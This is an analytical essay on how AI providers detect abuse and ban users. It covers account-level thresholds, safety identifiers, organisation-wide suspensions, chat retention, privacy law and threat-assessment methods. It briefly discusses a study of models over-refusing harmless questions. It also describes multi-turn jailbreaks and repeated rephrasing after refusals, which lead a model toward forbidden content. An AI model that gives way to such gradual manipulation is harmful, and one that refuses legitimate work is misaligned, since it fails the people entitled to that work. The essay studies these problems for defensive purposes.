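Anthropic links its warnings to API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". It does not explain how it sets the thresholds or whether they rise with the customer's traffic, which matters because larger apps collect more false flags. Suppose a writing app has 50,000 users and the same classifier as before, which wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. The app would collect about 50 false flags even if none of its users did anything wrong, while an app with 20 users would probably collect none. If the threshold were based on the number of flags,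 the larger app would be more likely to get a warning simply because of its size. A threshold based on the share of flagged messages avoids that, but it could miss the man planning an assault, because his messages could be a tiny share of those from 50,000 users.

OpenAI's general process for API customers also begins with the organisation. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. The delay gives the business time to look for the person responsible, but it needs a record of which user sent each request, and a small developer may not have kept one.

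OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier to each request, a string of characters that marks which user the request came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create it by hashing the username or email address, which produces a code that is always the same for the same text but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that forty requests came from one person without learning who that person is. Developers don't have to send these identifiers, but OpenAI recommends them for products in which individuals interact with a model.

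Under the cybersecurity rules, if an organisation doesn't send identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. If it does send them, OpenAI may instead cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. This gives businesses a good reason to send identifiers, and it benefits innocent customers, who would otherwise share the penalty. But customers can't decide whether the app they use sends an identifier, and they probably don't know whether it does.

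Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so the business has to send the same one to each. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests sending a session ID. Session IDs usually change between visits, so someone who returned every night without logging in could look like thirty different people after a month.

A mistaken block can also be hard to undo. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it may block that user's identifier from its models completely, and it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier. A business using the models could give the person a new one, which would help a wrongly blocked customer but also let an abusive one back in. OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so it relies on them to enforce its decision.

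Many developers reach a model through another company that passes requests on to several providers. OpenRouter is one such company, and its *User tracking* warns that requests without a user identifier all share one identity when they reach the provider, so a block that one person triggers can affect the developer's whole account. Vercel runs a similar service, and its *Safety identifiers* explains how developers can add an identifier to each request. The provider can single out one user only if every company in between passes the identifier along.

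Anthropic also makes user IDs optional, and leaves more of the work to the business. Its *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that businesses keep an ID for every request and warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. A business often knows more about its customers than Anthropic does, but it loses revenue when it suspends one, which can make it reluctant to do so. Cox, an internet company, cut off far more subscribers for unpaid bills than for copyright infringement.

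Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system for large corporate customers in which software examines a rolling window of a company's traffic for serious misuse and sends any flags directly to the company. The company's own staff review the flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read the messages. Staff at a bank or a drug company are better placed than an outsider to recognise ordinary work in their field, but they may be less reliable when the person under suspicion is a senior colleague.

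### When a whole organisation loses access

On a Friday in April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at once at Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Its notice, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, referred to "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy but did not name the rule. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, said the company had no idea what it had done.

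Employees lost their conversation histories, the connections between Claude and other software, and the custom "skills" they used in their daily work. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). By then Molina's complaint had spread widely online, and the outlet could not tell whether the publicity had influenced the decision.

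Molina later wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) also treats it as one, but this is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, so it adds little independent support. What set off the classifiers is not publicly known. One employee may have asked something alarming, or dozens may have asked ordinary questions about moving money, which together looked like fraud.

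Human review did not prevent the mistake. Anthropic said in its notice that its team had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings" before it revoked access. If reviewers mainly saw the signals the software picked out, they could easily have repeated its error. A reviewer looking for an innocent explanation would also want to know what the company does and how the flags were spread among its employees, because the classifier is more likely to be at fault if sixty people have one flag each than if one person has all sixty.

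The staff of a company are especially likely to trigger the same error because they work on the same subject. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a later post on Hacker News, someone at an agricultural firm complained that Anthropic had banned the firm. The firm didn't know why, and wondered whether it was because of their conversations about fertiliser. The post is unconfirmed, and the guess may be wrong. But some fertilisers can be used to make explosives, and almost anyone at a farming company might ask about them. An account-wide threshold would count each of those questions as separate evidence.

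That firm's administrators couldn't see its usage or billing either, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. They were best able to find out who had done what, so the ban made it harder for the firm to deal with any real abuser.

Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse involves stolen corporate credentials. In that case, the provider needs to disable the credentials quickly, but banning all of the company's employees would punish the victims of the theft.

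A company's ban can also affect a person's own account. In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, an OpenAI customer complained that a termination notice linked to the customer's company had also ended a personal ChatGPT subscription and access to years of conversations. This complaint is also unconfirmed and comes from the person affected.

According to Anthropic's current help page, when an organisation is "on hold" because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can still log in, see which organisation is affected, and ask for a review. This protects the person's own account but doesn't restore the tools they need for work. To protect those as well, the provider would have to find the user responsible before acting, or give the business a short deadline to do so. It could reserve an immediate shutdown of the whole organisation for cases where the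 business itself is behind the abuse or the danger is too urgent to wait.

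## Privacy limits on watching and remembering users

A provider can't notice that a man has asked about the same woman on twenty nights unless it keeps his conversations from those nights. It also has to keep everyone else's, because it can't know in advance which conversations will matter. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so the stored chats are sensitive even when nobody has done anything wrong. A hacker, a court or a curious employee could gain access to them.

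### Who can read a chat

OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors open consumer chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of the last.

Anthropic describes a narrower default. Its employees can't open a consumer's conversations unless the user shares them as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy, in which case only designated safety staff may look. The difference is smaller for users who allow training, because a few of the people who train Claude may also see their chats. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID first, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

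According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google's reviewers, some of whom work for contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to improve the product and enforce its rules. Users can stop review for product improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but they can't stop review for enforcement. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. This protects the user, but it also means a contractor reading an abusive chat can't tell if it is the user's twentieth.

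None of the three companies lets a consumer opt out of review for abuse.

### How long providers keep chats

The retention periods differ much more. The table compares the consumer terms in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice. The period for Anthropic's temporary ("incognito") chats comes from its terms for business plans.

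| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as "reasonably necessary"; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Removed, unless a human reviewer has seen them |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
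| Chats kept for longer | Banned content and accounts: no stated limit | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; their scores: up to 7 years | Chats seen by a reviewer: up to 3 years |

All three companies also make exceptions for legal duties and for preventing abuse.

A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but the provider can still keep it for a time. If the man planning against his former partner used temporary chats in ChatGPT, OpenAI could still have the chats from all twenty nights on the final night. If he used Gemini, Google would have only about the last three nights, unless it had kept some chats longer to prevent abuse.

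Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't fully separate one chat from the next. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that safety features may still draw on earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

Deletion leaves a bigger gap in pattern detection because the user decides what disappears. If the man deletes each chat the next morning, OpenAI or Anthropic will have at most about a month of them unless some are flagged and kept, which is unlikely because each message looks harmless on its own. Deletion can also hurt an innocent user. If the novelist deletes her character notes after a classifier has flagged a torture scene, a reviewer may see the scene without the notes that explain it.

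Anthropic keeps scores longer than the text of chats, which creates a similar problem. Once the text of a flagged chat is gone, the company may know that it scored highly but be unable to check whether it was fiction. Facebook counts a strike for only one year. Storing a score for seven years doesn't mean counting it for that long, but a provider should give very little weight to a score it can no longer check.

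Most flags for a rare danger are false, so much of the burden of longer retention falls on innocent users. Under Anthropic's terms, their flagged chats could stay on file for up to two years. Anthropic may also use those chats to train its safety models, even if the users have opted out of training.

A provider can't fully guarantee deletion. In 2025, a court order in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, including temporary ones. OpenAI had been keeping them since mid-May, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, and its duty to do so ended on 26 September. Anything a provider stores for safety may become evidence in an unrelated dispute.

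### When a business contract rules out storage

Some businesses buy access with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after processing a request. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones, so it can't detect that someone has sent 300 versions of the same forbidden request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps because US law requires it to report such material.

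In June 2026, Anthropic decided that this gap was too dangerous for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and began keeping all business conversations with them for 30 days. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in August that it was testing a way to keep zero retention for its own most advanced models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

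Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic responded with the system in which a customer's own staff review the flags and can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. This temporarily reopens the gap that the rule was meant to close, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on these businesses' traffic.

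OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under an encryption key only the customer has. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but doesn't see the messages unless the customer chooses to share them for an appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet check whether the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

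This arrangement suits an honest business with good records, but it works less well when the customer is the abuser and has no reason to share anything. OpenAI then has to decide from a label such as "violence, high severity", which could apply to either the novelist or the man with the former partner. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the challenges for such designs.

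Either company's system would be hard to extend to consumers, because both depend on a business that can investigate its own employees or customers. If an individual user held the key and received the alerts, the man would be the only person to learn that software had flagged his plans.

### European limits on monitoring and automated bans

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Consent would be a poor basis for monitoring abuse because the worst abusers would withdraw it. OpenAI and Google rely mainly on "legitimate interests" instead. This basis allows a company to process data when it needs to for a genuine purpose, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh that purpose. Google counts the public's interest in safety as well as its own. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced,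 used the same basis. OpenAI also relies on a person's "vital interests" in emergencies, such as when it detects that a teenager may be in danger.

A provider has to strike this balance separately for each way it monitors users or stores their chats. It can defend an automated check for attack plans more easily than letting staff browse chats, and it would struggle to justify keeping every unflagged chat for years in case one turned out to matter. Users can object to monitoring based on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. An objection from the man planning an assault would probably fail, but one from a user whose only flag had been dismissed by a reviewer might succeed.

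Data about health and sexuality makes this harder, because the GDPR requires a further justification for using it. A provider can't scan all its chats for violence without also scanning conversations about depression. The man's chats also contain his former partner's name, working hours and parking space. She has rights over that information too, but she can't exercise those rights because she doesn't know the chats exist.

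Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but the person must still be able to contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Whether a ban is significant enough for the rule to apply depends partly on who receives it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this view of the UK version of the rule in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* An automated ban could cost the novelist income, because she uses the model to earn a living, while the man who torments the model would lose only a pastime. A provider seldom knows beforehand how a ban will affect a user, so it would be safest to treat every ban as significant.

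According to VinciWorks, the Dutch regulator fined Uber because its software deactivated drivers' accounts without meaningful human assessment. Some deactivations were only temporary, so a provider shouldn't assume an automatic pause is minor.

In the second case, Meta had removed a few posts by the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche and "shadowbanned" him, meaning it reduced how many people saw his posts. The court found that only the shadowban affected him significantly, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Meta could have relied on the contract exception, but no human had intervened and Vandendriessche had no way to contest the shadowban. By the same reasoning, a single automated refusal probably falls outside Article 22, but an automated ban on someone who relies on the service for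 work could fall within it.

Adding a person at the end of the process may not stop a decision from counting as automated. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A classifier's flag could count as a decision in the same way if a reviewer approves almost everything it flags. For this reason, the ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* advises companies to check each stage of their moderation separately.

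In policy text reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic tells users that it makes no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It bans so many accounts that careful human review of each ban seems unlikely, but the statement could still be true if the reviews are very quick, or if Anthropic doesn't consider the effects of most bans significant.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, though a company can refuse if it has overriding grounds. A provider needs some record of banned users, because a user who could erase everything could sign up again without being recognized. OpenAI relies on this exception to keep data about banned accounts. It normally removes a phone number from its systems 30 days after someone permanently deletes an account, but not if it had disabled the account for a violation.

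A provider can recognise a returning user from an identifier and a short note of what happened, without keeping hundreds of private conversations. It could keep the full transcript until the time for an appeal has passed, since the transcript may clear the user, and then keep only the identifier and the note. OpenAI's open-ended retention period would be easier to defend if it treated transcripts and notes separately.

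### When a government orders the monitoring

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government. It doesn't stop a company from reading its users' chats on its own initiative, but it can apply if the company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests under federal rules as government searches. It included tests that the rules authorised but didn't require, partly because the government had encouraged them.

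If a law required providers to scan every chat for violent plans, a defendant could argue that the scan was a search without a warrant. If the court agreed, prosecutors might lose the transcript as evidence. Federal law on child sexual abuse material reduces this risk by requiring providers to report apparent material they find, without requiring them to look for it. The risk matters much less for bans, because a provider doesn't need admissible evidence to close an account.

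### The case for confidential chats

During the dispute over deleted chats, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The argument is that people who are frightened by their own thoughts won't discuss them if they expect a stranger to read the conversation, and then the model can't calm them down or suggest help. The man who writes on some nights that he would never really do it may be one of these people.

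Legal privilege would achieve only part of this. It prevents a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said, but the lawyer still hears and remembers it. Altman objected to outsiders obtaining chats through a lawsuit, so OpenAI could scan every chat for abuse without contradicting him. Professional confidentiality also has exceptions for danger. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. If chatbots followed the same rules, the novelist's conversations would be confidential, but the man's might not be.

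Two studies, neither involving chatbots, offer some evidence that surveillance and disclosure deter people. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that readers viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics less often after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. In a 2014 study comparing US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have said less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Defenders of confidential chats fear a similar effect, but the estimate seems large for a rule that directly affects only people in treatment.

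Users dislike finding out that a provider has kept their chats. VentureBeat reported that one complaint about the 2025 court order drew more than a million views. But people can be angry about retention and still confide in ChatGPT.

In June 2025, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned the user, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Victims' families are suing OpenAI, arguing that it lost a chance to prevent the attack and that ChatGPT had reinforced the user's violent thinking. Nobody has yet proved that telling the police would have saved anyone. But confidentiality is a weak defence for OpenAI, because it had already examined the account, which took some of the user's privacy without protecting the victims.

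The lawsuits could also discourage providers from monitoring chats. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, warns that a company that screens chats may face heavier liability than one that doesn't. If it voluntarily gives a chat to the police, it may face a privacy claim instead. 정 recommends that companies decide in advance who will judge threats and by what criteria, and keep a tamper-proof record of each decision.

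Confidentiality is a strong argument against letting staff read ordinary chats or sharing them with outsiders. It is a much weaker argument against an automated check for threats to a particular person, especially if a human sees the chat only when there is good reason to worry.

### Ways to watch less

Logging staff access to conversations barely reduces a provider's ability to detect abuse. OpenAI logs all access to user content. Anthropic logs each review of a retained business conversation with its most capable models, and the reviewer can't change the log. Logs discourage snooping and help a company trace a leak. They don't reduce the amount of data that software scans or stores, and they don't show whether a reviewer who had a good reason to open a chat misunderstood it.

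If human reviewers see only the chats that score above a certain threshold, most users' chats will never be read by a person. But the provider will miss anyone whose messages all score low, such as the man who asks about shifts and parking.

Keeping chats for less time leaves less for a hacker to steal or a court to demand, but it makes slow patterns of abuse harder to detect. With a 30-day window, a user who tries a new version of a forbidden request every five weeks would always seem to be trying for the first time, unless an earlier attempt had been flagged and kept. The provider could delete the chats and keep short summaries, which would preserve more of the pattern, but a summary such as "asks when his former partner leaves work" is about as sensitive as the conversation itself.

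Aggregate analysis protects individuals most. Software summarises many chats, removes identifying details and groups similar chats, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio tool works roughly like this. It can show that many people have started using the same trick to get malware, so the provider can build a classifier for it. But the minimum size also hides a man acting alone. If his chats over twenty nights are about his former partner, removing the partner's name would remove the detail that connects them.

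To find a user whose abuse shows only across several weeks of chats, a provider would need software that compares those chats. It could limit the intrusion by having the software look only for a few serious patterns, such as repeated questions about the movements of someone who seems to be real. It could also show a reviewer only the chats that form the pattern, with enough of the surrounding conversation to check whether the user is writing fiction.

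## Telling rehearsal of harm from fiction, anger and research

Once software has picked out a worrying pattern, a human reviewer has to work out what it means, and violent words are a poor guide. Take two invented messages. The novelist wrote the first:

> Tom waits by her car with the knife. He's waited there every Thursday since she left him. The reader should know before she does that he'll kill her. Can you slow the scene down and cut the rain?

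The man planning against his former partner wrote the second:

> She finishes at ten on Thursdays now, not nine. Car's still by the fence. I'd never kill her, the knife's just so she listens. What do I say so she doesn't walk off?

Both messages mention a knife, a killing, a parked car and a Thursday. A classifier that scores wording could easily rate the novelist's message higher, because her character means to kill and the man denies that he does.

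The important difference is where the facts come from. The novelist wants a better paragraph, and she can change when the woman in her story finishes work if the chapter needs a later hour. The man had to correct himself because the time of a real shift had changed, and he wants to know what to say to a woman face to face.

### What attackers reveal beforehand

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence against a target. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines leakage, one of the field's main concepts, as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. It includes diaries as well as remarks to other people. Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert Kennedy in 1968, wrote in his diary for months that Kennedy must die, and told a garbage collector that he would kill him. A chat with a model falls somewhere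 between a diary entry and a remark to another person.

Many attackers reveal signs of their intent to other people beforehand, which is known as leakage. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study of 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, found that 35 of them, or 56 per cent, had done so. Seven out of eight of those under 18 had leaked, compared with about half of the adults. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people who attacked between 2016 and 2020. Two-thirds had made threatening or otherwise concerning communications, but only 76 had threatened to harm anyone, and 41 had threatened the eventual target.

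The figures depend heavily on the definition. CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026) notes that a narrow definition covers things like threats and hit lists, while a broad one can include an obsessive interest in firearms or past attackers. A broader definition catches more attackers, but also many more people who will never hurt anyone. All these attacks predate ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how many attackers would confide in a chatbot.

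The FBI and the Secret Service studied attackers and looked at how many had leaked their intent beforehand. Those figures don't tell a reviewer how likely someone who has talked of violence is to attack. Silver and colleagues warn readers not to treat the behaviours they found as predictive.

*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the reviewer's question because it included people who didn't become violent. It surveyed 257 adults in the United States and Canada who admitted to having made an explicit threat. Of these, 133 later committed or attempted violence and 124 did not. In the violent group, 81 had leaked their intent, compared with 17 in the other group, which made leakage about 4.4 times as common among those who became violent.

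Leakage was a strong signal in this sample, where 81 of the 98 people who leaked became violent. But more than half of the whole sample became violent. If one user in 100,000 were preparing an attack and leakage raised the odds by the same factor as in the sample, the odds for a user who leaked would still be only about 1 in 22,500. The survey also relied on people's memories of their own conduct, and its definition of violence included shoving and spitting.

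Threats made directly to the target were even less useful for telling the groups apart. About 83 per cent of the violent participants had made one, compared with 73 per cent of the others. When Almond and colleagues considered all the behaviours together, the best predictors of violence were planning or preparation, a sudden increase in activity related to the target, and a first act of aggression unrelated to the plan. Each was associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence.

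### Six questions for a flagged history

A reviewer should first check whether the history involves a real person or place. A name is weak evidence, since fictional characters have names too. A detail the user learned rather than made up, such as a change to someone's work shift, is better evidence, and the reviewer can usually spot one without identifying the person. A history with no named target can still be dangerous, since about a third of the shooters in the FBI study attacked only random members of the public.

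The next things to check are whether the user discusses a weapon or other method, and whether they discuss a day or an opportunity. These details matter more than hateful language, according to *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, which compared 26 people who went on to right-wing extremist action with 48 who held similar views but didn't act. Across 119,473 social media posts, talk of violent action, planning and logistics was related to acting, while hateful or ideological content was not.

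Chats that contain no violence can also include signs of when a user might act. More than a quarter of the attackers in the Secret Service study left final messages or did things such as ending a lease or giving away their possessions. Showing reviewers as little as possible protects privacy, but a reviewer who sees only the violent chats would miss a question about ending a lease.

The reviewer should then look for requests for practical steps that would be useful outside the chat, such as how to keep someone talking. Finding none is less reassuring than it seems, because only nine of the FBI's 63 shooters approached or watched their target beforehand, and only six researched the site. Silver and colleagues think this is because the shooters often already knew the people and places they attacked. A man planning to attack a woman he used to live with may likewise have little left to look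 up.

Reading the messages in date order can show whether they are growing more specific. A user who starts with "I hate her" and over several weeks goes on to discuss her working hours and then a particular evening is more worrying than one who writes "I hate her" every night. Novels grow more specific too, but a novelist finishes the scene and goes on to another.

If the messages suddenly stop, the reviewer shouldn't assume that the danger has passed. *Going Dark* (2025), a case study of the man who killed five people at an American newspaper in 2018, explores the hypothesis that online activity falls as offline activity rises before a planned attack. This is only a hypothesis, and most users who go quiet have probably just lost interest.

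When a user rephrases a request after a refusal, the reviewer should compare what changes with what stays the same, though rephrasing once or twice means little. A novelist who can't get a medical detail may drop it and have the character faint, because the scene matters more to her than the fact. A user who wants the fact will keep asking for it, first as part of a story, then as a hypothetical, then as research.

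Finally, the reviewer should look for one innocent explanation that fits the whole history. A different excuse for each of twenty messages doesn't meet that standard, because it is easy to excuse a message on its own. For example, the man might have asked about her shift because he wanted to return a box of her things, and about the parking because he worried about her walking alone in the dark.

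In a case Meloy and O'Toole describe, Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist in 1966 that he had fantasised about shooting people from the campus tower with a deer rifle. The psychiatrist took no action, and later explained that students often made similar references to violence. That explanation was reasonable for a violent fantasy alone, but it didn't account for the specific place and weapon Whitman named, or for his admission that he had twice beaten his wife. Five months later he killed his wife and mother, then shot people from the tower.

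### What a structured instrument can add

Professionals often use a structured instrument so that they consider the same factors in every case. One of the best studied is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which is meant for people who may carry out a terrorist attack alone. It has 18 items. Ten are longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance combined with moral outrage. The other eight are warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack:

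- Pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack.
- Fixation: an increasingly intense preoccupation with a person or cause.
- Identification: seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers.
- Novel aggression: a first act of violence, separate from the plan, that tests whether the person can do it.
- Energy burst: an increase in activities related to the target.
- Leakage, as defined above.
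- Last resort: growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence.
- Direct threat: threatening the target or warning the police.

The assessor marks which items are present and then makes a judgement. There is no official total score, but researchers have tested whether people with more items were more likely to have been violent. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined four such studies and found a correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Established tools for predicting violence or reoffending usually reach 0.3 to 0.5.

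The reviewers found that result suspiciously high. The four studies had only 238 participants in total, and their correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. In the study with the highest correlation, only two of the 44 participants had committed extremist violence. All four studies examined cases whose outcomes were already known, so none tested whether TRAP-18 can predict an attack. *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol* (2022) argues that accurate prediction for an individual is probably impossible because attacks are so rare, but that the items can still be useful for deciding whom to help or watch.

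Chat text may also contain too little information to score the items. Kupper and Meloy coded 17 of the 18 items from attackers' manifestos alone, which suggests that language can be enough. But people write manifestos to explain themselves, which a man asking about parking isn't doing. The risk is clearer in a study that Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed, in which researchers working from public information about known attackers had to leave half of the items unscored on average.

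A reviewer at an AI provider could often judge fixation and planning from the chats, but would not see novel aggression, or a threat made to the woman herself, unless the user mentioned it. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors* (2025) examined 11 severe attacks at German schools and found that, in every case, people had noticed other warning behaviours before the first leakage or direct threat. They could usually recognise these behaviours only if they knew something about the student's wider life, which a provider seldom does.

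People may also leave the most revealing details out of what they type. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* used American court records and found that attackers tended to express general support for their cause in writing and online, but more often shared their intent and specific plans aloud and offline. It is unclear whether people treat a chatbot more like a public forum or a trusted friend.

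TRAP-18 would also be the wrong instrument for the man with the former partner, because he has no ideology. Almond and colleagues mention guidelines designed for stalking, which would suit him better. In either case, a provider should use the items as a reminder of what to look for, not as an automatic score.

### How well software and people judge intent

Some researchers are trying to detect hostile intent from how a whole conversation develops. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) studied multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model towards forbidden content over several messages. They converted each conversation into a path through a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and trained classifiers on the path's shape.

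The classifiers' first results were nearly perfect, but mostly because they could use the number of turns. A provider that relied on length would wrongly flag novelists, whose conversations are long too. The opening turns also predicted attacks better than chance and more reliably than the existing filters used for comparison, but beating chance is far too weak a basis for a ban. The method is also meant to detect people manoeuvring a model into breaking its rules, which the man with the former partner mostly doesn't need to do.

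*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests what happens when harmless users explain themselves. It gives 14 models questions that sound harmful but come from simulated users with innocent purposes. There are four conditions. In the first, the model gets only the question, and in the second, it gets the question and the full purpose together. The other two continue for several turns. In one, the user gradually explains the purpose, and in the other, the user only objects and keeps asking. Comparing these last two separates the effect of explanation from the effect of persistence.

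Providers could adapt this design for reviewers, but they would have to add dishonest users who give the same explanations. A model that accepts every explanation would do very well with harmless users, while safety depends on how many additional dangerous users' explanations it would accept.

Human judgement can be inconsistent, even among trained practitioners. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues describe a test of another extremism instrument, the ERG22+, in which 33 trained practitioners assessed two cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 for the first case and 0.59 for the second. Agreement between two experienced researchers who assessed 50 cases was 0.93. Experienced practitioners also agreed more than the others did on the first case, with 0.55 compared with 0.29.

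When reviewers disagree this much, the outcome for a user depends partly on who reviews the case. For serious cases, a provider should have two people read the history separately and compare their reasons before either learns the other's conclusion. Agreement between them wouldn't prove the decision correct, because two people can make the same mistake.

### Innocent people who look dangerous

A user who writes fiction may still be rehearsing harm. The Secret Service found that 37 of the 180 attackers it studied had an excessive or inappropriate interest in violence, and some of them expressed it by writing lyrics or novellas. A reviewer should ask whether the story would still work if its real-world details were wrong. If the user accepts any change to the plot but insists on the correct closing time of a real shop, the story is probably a cover.

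Security researchers look suspicious by almost every measure. They name a real system, discuss how and when to attack it, ask for practical steps and rephrase when the model refuses. Their work is innocent because the system's owner has permitted it, but that permission rarely appears in the chat. A provider can ask for evidence, such as a contract or the published rules of a company that pays people to find flaws. Permission is much easier to check than a person's intentions towards a former partner.

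People with intrusive thoughts are easier to harm by mistake. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be horrified by unwanted thoughts of stabbing their own child and ask a model every night whether the thoughts make them dangerous. Software could mistake these repeated questions for a growing fixation on a real victim, but the person is usually seeking reassurance. They often hide the knives or avoid being alone with the child, whereas someone planning an attack tries to get closer to the target.

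A reviewer also shouldn't treat a diagnosis as evidence of danger. In an American Psychiatric Association article, Meloy advised assessors to "focus on an individual's behaviors in the moment" and on whether the person is moving towards violence.

People venting rage may use the most violent language of all. Someone who has just lost a job might write that he will kill his manager, and no longer mean it the next morning. The reviewer should look at what he asks for once the anger cools. The threat was probably just anger if he wants help with his CV, but probably more than that if he asks when the manager leaves the building.

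Even a sincere threat may be a sign of despair. The Violence Project, which studies mass shootings, found that attackers who leaked their plans were more likely to have been suicidal and to have had counselling. One of its researchers suggested that such threats may be best understood as "a cry for help". This is a good reason to offer help, but not to dismiss the danger, since the people studied did attack.

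The hardest cases involve victims describing an abuser. A woman preparing to leave a violent husband may write about his gun, the hours when he is out and the day she plans to go. Her messages become more specific as the day approaches, and if the model refuses to help, she will rephrase because she is frightened. A reviewer who counted warning signs could easily mistake her for someone planning an attack.

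### Applying the questions

The six questions separate the novelist from the man quite well, but the first five barely separate him from the woman planning to leave.

| | The novelist | The man with the former partner | The woman leaving her husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person or place? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Means and timing? | Yes, inside the story | Yes | Yes, his gun and his hours |
| Practical steps? | Sometimes a fact for a scene | Yes, for approaching her | Yes, for getting away |
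| More specific over weeks? | Within each book | Yes | Yes |
| Rephrases after refusals? | Yes, and changes the scene | Yes, and keeps the question | Yes, and explains the danger |
| Innocent account that fits everything? | Yes | No | Yes |

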